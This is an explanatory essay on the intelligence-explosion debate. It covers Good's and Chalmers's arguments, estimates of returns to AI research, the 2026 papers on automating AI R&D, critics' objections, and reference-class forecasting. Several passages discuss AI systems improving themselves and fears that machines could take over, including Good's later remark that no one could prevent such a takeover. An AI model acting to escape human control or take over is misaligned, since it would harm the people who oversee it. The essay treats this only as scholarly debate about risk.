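# Belief in an Imminent Intelligence Explosion: Why Experts and the Public Split into Acceptance and Rejection

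## What the claim says and what counts as accepting it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the work of improving AI. Each generation of systems does this work faster than the last, until years of progress take months or less. The Singularity is an older and looser name, which some writers use for this process and others for the unrecognisable world they expect afterwards. Most versions end in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Proponents think an intelligence explosion is likely and sceptics think it is unlikely, but people on either side may hold any view on whether it would do harm.

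Both camps contain informed people, and many of them are very sure. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2011) wrote that some intelligent people had told him "with utter certainty" that the idea was tosh, while others had told him just as firmly that it should be a central concern of humanity. This is an anecdote in which Nielsen names nobody and gives no count, but it illustrates the puzzle well. Informed people should agree if the evidence is strong and be unsure if it is weak, yet the people he had met were neither in agreement nor in doubt. Nielsen suspected overconfidence and cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. Overconfidence may well explain the certainty, but not why some people become certain that the explosion is coming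 and others that it is nonsense.

### From Good's paper to the AI companies

The founding text is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual tasks would also design better machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

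Good was already answering a sceptic, the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that highly intelligent people could evidently overlook the intelligence explosion, as the film-maker James Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Bowden had pictured a machine that stopped at the human level, but Good guessed that double the money would produce one well above it.

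Good never used the word "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had used it in the 1950s, and the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized it, first in a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni* (which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling" at the idea) and then in a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The paper treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event, whereas von Neumann, as Vinge read him, had meant only the acceleration of ordinary technology. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in computers, in large networks, in people working through very close computer interfaces, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. His term therefore covers more than a runaway process of AI improving AI.

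The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public and changed its meaning again. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so quickly that it transforms human life irreversibly, and in which humans merge with their machines. Self-improving AI plays a part, but Kurzweil attributes the change mainly to a general law of exponential growth, which he finds in all technology and in biological evolution. His account is hard to reconcile with Vinge's, because Vinge thought that at the Singularity "our models must be discarded", while Kurzweil uses his own model to estimate how powerful machine intelligence will be after it, at the end of the century.

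In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom shifted attention to survival with his book *Superintelligence*. He compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and asks how people might set the starting conditions to make an intelligence explosion "survivable".

By 2026 AI companies were writing about the subject as part of their business. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June, on its progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) cites both reports. Its many co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In November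 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

Some executives went further and announced that the Singularity had arrived. Their statements from the spring and summer of 2026, which the journalist Harsh Shivam compares in *AI singularity explained*, made different claims. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed. But Altman's essay from the previous year had described only a "larval" form of self-improvement, which it distinguished from AI that rewrites its own code without human help.

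*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), published in October, is a lecture Clark gave to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He defines the Singularity broadly, as a loop in which AI speeds up science and science then speeds up AI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports the extreme scenario he presented, in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 per cent a year. That would be astonishing growth for a rich country, but economists could still describe the result with ordinary statistics, whereas Vinge's Singularity was supposed to be the point where such descriptions fail.

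### Five claims under one name

With the word stretched this far, a person who calls the idea obvious or absurd may have any of five claims in mind.

- Human-level AI is possible. Human-level AI means AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as human workers. Surveys define it in differing ways, and their results shift with the definition.
- Human-level AI is near.
- Human-level AI would set off an intelligence explosion.
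- The explosion would be fast.
- The result would be dangerous.

"Near" has no agreed meaning. Nielsen allowed a hundred years, Vinge in 1993 allowed thirty, and the AI Futures Project allowed about one in its headline. Someone who rejects the one-year timeline may still accept Nielsen's.

Whether human-level AI would set off an explosion depends a good deal on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research in a day. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as efficient. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, done at four times the speed, so it takes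 half as long as the last one. If r is one half, the software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, so the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, even though no human is holding it back.

By definition, an intelligence explosion squeezes years of progress into months, but the length of the takeoff, the whole passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, remains open. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts many years, though writers draw these lines in different places. Bostrom kept "fast" for minutes to days. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a "hard" takeoff of perhaps under a hundred hours and a "soft" one of years, in which people might argue afterwards about when it had begun. Muehlhauser (2012), replying to a critic, defined an intelligence explosion as requiring only that a program improve itself until it vastly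 outperformed humans. That definition is easier to accept because it sets no deadline.

Some people accept only some of the five claims. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he believed artificial general intelligence, a common name for roughly human-level AI, had effectively been achieved. That commits him to the first two claims, but not to any claim about a runaway. Kurzweil expects a transformation within decades but thinks it will follow a smooth curve, so Vinge listed him under soft takeoff. Kurzweil also calls the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian", and mentions that the computer scientist Bill Joy, who shares his view of exponential progress, disagrees with him about what it will mean.

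Good's own case shows most clearly that someone can believe in the explosion without believing it is dangerous. His 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which, as Barrat points out, people who quote the passage often leave out. In 1998, in a short autobiography for an award ceremony, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition meant no one could prevent the machines from taking over. The text was not read aloud at the ceremony and is known mainly through Barrat, who got a copy from Good's assistant. If it reflects his settled view, Good went from hope to dread while still believing the machines would come.

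Vinge thought the danger depended on the speed of the takeoff. In 2005 he saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one.

A person can also fear what present AI systems do in careless or hostile hands without expecting an intelligence explosion, so a poll that finds widespread fear of AI does not show widespread belief in an explosion. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, a reply to Altman and Musk, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes through several definitions of the Singularity and finds that the world meets none of them. Yet he readily grants that poorly controlled AI exists, and says it is nothing new. His evidence also illustrates how easily different claims about AI get mixed up. He cites employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. That is a fair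 point against anyone who says AI already matches human workers across the board, but it has little bearing on whether AI is speeding up AI research, which could happen inside a few laboratories while the rest of the labour market looked much as before.

### What a yes or a no can hide

Even for a single claim, "Do you believe it?" is a poor question, because the answer may stand for a probability. Good was a Bayesian statistician, so he treated belief as a matter of degree. Although he was an atheist, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could still change his mind. Nielsen asks what range of probabilities for the Singularity a reasonable person could defend. Vinge, a famous proponent, conceded in 1993 that "maybe it won't happen at all", called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" in 2005, and in 2007 gave a whole talk on what would follow if it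 never came. Yet he also thought it was the most likely non-catastrophic future. A yes-or-no questionnaire would have counted him as a believer without recording his doubts.

The answer may also reflect a willingness to act, which does not require thinking an explosion is likely. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. A signatory might put the chance of an explosion at one in twenty and still want those tools ready. Someone else might think an explosion is more likely than not and change nothing in their life, perhaps because they see nothing useful to do.

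Accepting the claim may also signal membership of a group, as well as a view about the future, because its believers have a name and a community. Kurzweil uses "singularitarian" for someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on its implications for their own life. Likewise, a scientist who laughs at the Singularity may think it unlikely, or may simply not want colleagues to take them for a singularitarian.

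The main kinds of study measure different parts of this. Surveys of AI researchers mostly collect probabilities and dates, or ratings of how sound the argument is. Forecasting tournaments also collect probabilities, and organisers can score them once the outcome is known to identify superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Public opinion polls tend to cover worry about AI and support for policies, so they measure views on danger and willingness to act more than views on the explosion itself. Interviews are the best source on group identity and on the reasons people give in their own words. Experiments on judgement and persuasion measure how much people's answers change after they read or hear something, and those answers may be probabilities or only levels of concern.

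### Two ways to judge an unusual claim

A student says she will finish her thesis by June because she has two chapters left and each takes about a month. She is taking the inside view, which means judging a claim by the process that would make it true. Her brother asks how long the last dozen students in her department took from the same stage, and learns that most needed another year. He is taking the outside view, which means judging a claim by how similar claims have turned out. The dozen students are his reference class, and she can object that half of them had jobs and don't belong in it. They might also notice that their disagreement depends on whether her supervisor will demand another experiment. That question is a crux if the answer would change one of their minds.

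Early arguments about the Singularity used both the inside and the outside view. Vinge took the inside view when he reasoned from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also recorded an outside-view objection from the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and answered it only by committing himself to a range of dates. But the closest precedent Vinge could see was the rise of humankind among the animals, and anyone who starts from that reference class will find a sudden and total change much less strange than someone who starts from thirty years of disappointed enthusiasts.

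Vinge acknowledged that his prediction depended on how much computing the brain does. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants thought computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity", and hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s. Evidence could settle his disagreement with the minority, but it would have settled little with the physicist Roger Penrose, who speculated that thought may require effects from quantum physics. Someone who doubts that an ordinary computer can think at all has no reason to change their mind when computers get faster.

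## The argument step by step, and the steps critics refuse

I. J. Good argued in a few lines that if a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good (1959) had already made the same argument in an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, where he said the explosion would "clearly" occur.

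The step about design is almost true by definition, because a machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual must also beat everyone at design. The step to an explosion also requires the improvements to come faster and faster, and whether they would is an empirical question. Even if a machine can design a better one, we can't infer from that how much better it will be, how long the work will take, or whether the next improvement will be harder to find. The passage still reads like a deduction, and James Barrat, in his Gizmodo piece on Good, calls it "a simple and elegant proof".

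### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to turn Good's passage into a proper argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

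1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Penrose's speculation about quantum effects does little to weaken this case, because people could build artificial systems that use the same effects. Chalmers also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the objection that a machine wouldn't really understand anything doesn't contradict his premise.

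The second premise depends on whether the method that first produces human-level AI is easy to improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't make babies cleverer. Copying a brain has a similar limit, since a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies build today's leading systems this way, so the second premise is probably better supported than when Chalmers wrote.

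For the third premise, Chalmers lays out Good's reasoning as a chain. The first AI+ is somewhat more intelligent than its makers, so it can make something more intelligent again, and so on up to AI++. The chain holds only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, the first 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 per cent. Both chains begin with the same machine and the same first improvement, so observing that improvement would not show which chain was under way.

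Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, yet he spends only a few sentences on them. He expects that a 10 per cent gain in ability would lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. He cites Alan Turing as evidence. Turing's design ability, he suggests, was only a relatively small amount greater than an average person's, but it allowed him to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important.

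Chalmers's argument allows a slower timeline than the word "explosion" suggests. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject an explosion that fits years of progress into months.

Every premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages and decisions not to go ahead. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) objected that human life may end before anyone creates a singularity, and considered this the most serious problem with the argument. Chalmers had already allowed for this, which made his conclusion weaker. He thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the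 American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Chalmers (2012) replied to 26 commentaries on the paper and still held that superintelligence would arrive within centuries unless a defeater intervened.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of the think tank IEET that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, though the 2010 paper does define them. The argument's format helps to explain why it divides people. It has a few short premises that each seem to need little evidence, which can make some listeners think it is a proof and others suspect a trick.

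### How one number decides the outcome

Economists can express the premise behind Good's "unquestionably" as a number, r, which measures the returns to research effort. Suppose again that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If r is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.59 times as much research as the one before. The AI does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or about 0.79, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

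Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 | about 4.4 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | about 53 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 1.5, any number of further doublings would fit within about 58 months of the start. If r is 0.7, the process never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and nobody would call it an explosion. Two people could agree on every other step and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks r is 1.5 and the other 0.7.

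An older version of the argument left out diminishing returns. Chalmers quotes a 1996 article in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work and that AIs do the work at that speed. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. This is the formula above with r infinitely large. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

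The example generously assumes that AI does all the research, that r never changes, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research done. The last assumption fails if there is a compute bottleneck, where researchers have plenty of ideas but too few computers to test them on. If doubling efficiency yields only 1.5 times as much research because experiments have to queue, each doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.06, times as long as the last. Progress then slows even though r, measured against the research actually done, is still 1.5.

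### What the estimates of r can support

The strongest current case for an explosion is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and colleagues. Part of its appeal is the size of the workforce it describes. If expert-level AI researchers cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million human researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

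For r, Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for an explosion, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten if the model is right, begin at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with a process that dies out.

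Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages that each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. This is quicker than the formula in the previous example would give for the same r, because the averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is odd, since Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as a reason to expect diminishing returns. If both parameters that make up r were half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

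The estimates of r may also be biased. They come from years in which companies were adding computers very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may be due to bigger machines. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after a system's main training, and including these would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to count researchers by counting published authors, which could bias the result either way.

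Chan and colleagues discuss three frictions besides diminishing returns. The first is the supply of computing power and data. Limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. The second is that some research tasks may stay hard to automate, though Chan and colleagues have no empirical data on which ones. The third is time, since training a leading system can take three months or more however clever its designers are. They call the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed" and conclude that an explosion is possible, though not certain, and deserves urgent preparation.

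### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

An estimate of r describes what would happen after full automation. A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, looked at the present instead. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), they ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers. They quote Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or something blocks the feedback loop.

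Cunningham and colleagues' test multiplies three quantities. The first is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, which they put at about 1. The second is how much AI capabilities rise when algorithms improve, which comes to about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. The third is how much research effort rises when capabilities do. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, so a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research more productive by over 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They add that it has been rising lately and could soon cross the threshold.

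This calculation is also sensitive to the first quantity, which is uncertain. It is 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Research effort could also be growing much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI systems writing code internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

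The two papers disagree less than their headlines suggest. Chan and colleagues cite the Cunningham calculation and accept that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are approaching it. Some of the remaining difference is in vocabulary, because Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. A person could reject an explosion in that sense and still expect years of progress in a few months.

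Company data come closest to direct observation. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document in which the estimated gain is roughly fourfold.

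Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. Even if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Proponents can point to AI's share, which rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, while sceptics can point out that the pace hasn't doubled. Both are reading the data correctly, but they disagree about whether the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first ones were.

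### Thorstad: ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones does not replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

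Proponents accept this, and r already takes it into account. They ask whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. In Thorstad's own semiconductor example, if transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. That makes r roughly 5. His leading example of declining research productivity is therefore also a case of very high returns, and growth would have been explosive if better chips had done the research themselves. The comparison somewhat overstates the returns for chips, because the effort figure includes spending on equipment as well as people. Still, falling research productivity is not enough to show that r is below 1.

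Thorstad's objection about intelligence itself is harder to answer. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Chan and colleagues need a way to estimate how much additional research better software provides. This is simple when better software means running more copies of the same system. When it means a more intelligent system, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call "potentially questionable".

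Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Chan and colleagues reply that automation could still overcome bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research, but they base this on a theoretical model. On physical limits, Chalmers answers that there is little reason to think human intelligence is anywhere near them.

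Thorstad's criticism of earlier proponents is more damaging. He points out that Chalmers's Turing example is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy improvements were still plentiful. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The model requires improvement to get easier as the system gets smarter. Bostrom illustrated this with computing's steady progress under roughly constant effort, but the effort was not constant. Thorstad also cites a 1960 paper that extrapolated accelerating population growth to an infinite population on 13 November 2026, though growth later slowed.

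Finally, he says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary the claim is depends on which past events an intelligence explosion would resemble, a question that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length.

### Chollet and Kelly: what intelligence is

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in 2017 that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of where intelligence comes from. In his view, a person's abilities depend on their body, their surroundings and above all the knowledge and tools of their civilisation, so a brilliant brain on its own has little power to build a better one. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he argued that it advances at a fairly steady pace while the resources going into it grow exponentially,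 which would put r far below 1.

The current version of the argument partly incorporates the first point. Good pictured a single machine designing its successor, while Chan and colleagues describe millions of AI workers inside a company, with access to all its tools and records. They also answer the second point. Past technologies had feedback loops too, as when better chips ran better chip-design software, but people still did most of the thinking, so each improvement sped up only part of the work. If AI takes over a growing share of the tasks, each improvement will speed up more of the work. The history of science might therefore be a poor guide, though this doesn't show that the new loop will be strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

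Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in the same year. He argued that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, not one quantity that can keep rising, and that a calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic. He has also long argued that thinking alone cannot solve most problems, because someone has to run the experiments and wait for the results.

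Chalmers had anticipated the first of these. He wrote that his argument doesn't require general intelligence, only some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. That ability would explode, and others would follow if they were closely enough connected to it. He didn't settle how closely they are connected, and the question is still open. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. They also expect progress to come in spurts. If a training method consists of two equally costly processes and AI makes only one of them more efficient, its overall efficiency can at most double before progress stalls.

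Kelly's point about experiments is stronger in some fields than in others. An AI system can test a change to a program and see the result quickly, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. His objection is therefore weaker against an explosion in AI software than against the idea that the rest of the world would be transformed soon afterwards. Even software research involves some waiting, though, because training runs can last for months.

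### Nielsen's multiplication

Michael Nielsen handled these doubts by giving each step a probability and multiplying them together. The steps were that human-level AI would arrive within a hundred years, that it would then quickly improve itself far beyond human intelligence, and that this would make the world unrecognisable. He argued only for ranges of probabilities, wide enough to reflect how little anyone understood about brains or AI.

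Nielsen's most extreme reasonable sceptic gives the three steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. His most extreme enthusiast gives each step 0.9 and gets 73 per cent. For more moderate people he suggests a range of roughly 1 to 50 per cent. The sceptic and the enthusiast differ by a factor of nine on each of the first two steps and by less than five on the last, but their final estimates differ by a factor of about 365 because the probabilities are multiplied. Nielsen thought that even one in 500 was edging towards a serious possibility for an event of this size. He attributed most of the scorn for the idea to its resemblance to science fiction.

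The last factor concerns the transformation of the world. Without it, the range for an intelligence explosion alone is 1 to 81 per cent.

The method has weaknesses that tend to lower its answer. It assumes that each event can happen only through the one before. Chalmers mentions exceptions, including people with enhanced brains and a system that is below human level overall but good at improving itself. Suppose the sceptic gives such routes a 2 per cent chance if human-level AI never arrives. The final answer then nearly triples, from 0.2 to about 0.56 per cent.

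The second number is also easy to set too low. A sceptic may give human-level AI a probability of 0.1 because they suspect that thought has some ingredient nobody has discovered. If human-level AI arrives, either the suspicion was wrong or the problem has been solved, so the same doubt shouldn't lower the probability of the next step. A sceptic who corrected for this might increase the second number from 0.1 to 0.5, which would raise the answer to 1 per cent.

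The estimate also depends on how many steps the argument is split into. Nielsen caps the probability of each step at 0.9, so with three steps the highest reasonable estimate is 73 per cent. If he had split the same story into six steps with the same limits, the ceiling would be 53 per cent, and a sceptic who gave every step 0.1 would end up at one in a million, even though nothing about the world had changed. Leaving steps out risks making the estimate too high, because people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than its parts allow, as experiments have found.

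## Which past events an intelligence explosion should be compared with

Nielsen's sceptic and his enthusiast both judged the idea by its mechanism. Many people instead hear that AI will soon transform everything, remember similar claims, and expect this one to turn out the same way. Someone who remembers doomsday cults will dismiss it, while someone who remembers the industrial revolution may not, even if both have read the same AI research.

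### Why forecasters trust past cases

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference-class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) explains that people can classify the same event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a fifty-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to eighty. Smokers are less likely than average to reach that age and marathon runners are probably more likely, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer compares her with. Comparing her only with women who do both seems fairer, but there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate, and with enough added detail she becomes the only member of her class.

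People usually treat the choice of comparison class as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability either face a version of the same problem or avoid it by leaving unclear why probabilities should guide decisions. Even a Bayesian like Good needs a reason to start from one comparison rather than another.

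Insurers can cope with the reference class problem because they make thousands of predictions and can check them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. An intelligence explosion is an individual case, so by this argument the tools can't settle which past events to compare it with.

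Forecasters still favour the outside view, because the inside view does so badly in ordinary planning. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, so they base their forecasts on their own plans and are too optimistic. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes writing a school curriculum with a team that expected to finish in about two years. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he guessed about two years like everyone else. The team continued, and finishing the curriculum took another eight years.

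Transport planners routinely apply this lesson. In *The outside view*, Collins reports that forecasters typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51 per cent. Planners for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail could correct their estimates using a database of past projects compiled by the megaproject researcher Bent Flyvbjerg.

A new railway resembles old railways in most of the ways that affect its budget, but there are no past intelligence explosions to compare a future one with. The bias that Kahneman and Lovallo describe also concerns people's own plans. It is therefore a good reason to distrust an AI company's deadline for automating its research, but a weaker reason to distrust an outsider who fears the company will meet it.

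### Seventy years without human-level AI

Sceptics often start with past predictions of AI. Good thought his machine would probably arrive before 2000. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. More than thirty years ago, Platt complained that people had already been making such claims for thirty years. These famous failures are not a fair sample of all dated forecasts, but anyone who starts from them will give little weight to a confident date.

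This class has a built-in weakness because predictions that something will happen for the first time all fail until one succeeds. We would see an unbroken run of failures a year before human-level AI as well as a century before it. Sceptics have also made bad predictions. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be able to do more than play chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

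Counting years instead of predictions gives a numerical estimate. The usual method is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. The rule treats each year as a trial that either produces human-level AI or doesn't, with the same unknown chance of success every time, and starts by assuming that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After n years of failure, the probability of failing again next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year also fails, the probability of failure the year after is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions over m years cancels most of the terms and gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the probability that all m years fail. The chance of success within m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

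AI got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting from then to 2026 gives 70 years of failure, so the chance for the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. But someone could object that researchers spent most of those years on methods that were never going to work, and that the count should start in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the present boom. That leaves 14 years of failure and a chance of 10/25, or 40 per cent. People can therefore reach either estimate without making an arithmetical mistake or overlooking a fact about AI.

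The rule also has an odd starting point. Before any evidence comes in, it puts the chance of success in the first year at one half and the chance in the first decade at 91 per cent. Anyone who had used it at Dartmouth would have expected human-level AI by 1966. Suppose we assume instead that the chance in the first year was only 1 in 300. The formula then becomes m/(n + m + 299), and the results for the next ten years change a great deal:

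| Start of the count | First-year chance of 1 in 2 | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 2012 | 40% | 3.1% |

The starting date now hardly matters, but only because the assumed 1 in 300 almost entirely determines the result. Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count. If each unit of research effort is a trial, and the next ten years bring as much AI research as all the years before them, Laplace's original rule gives a probability of about 50 per cent for those ten years.

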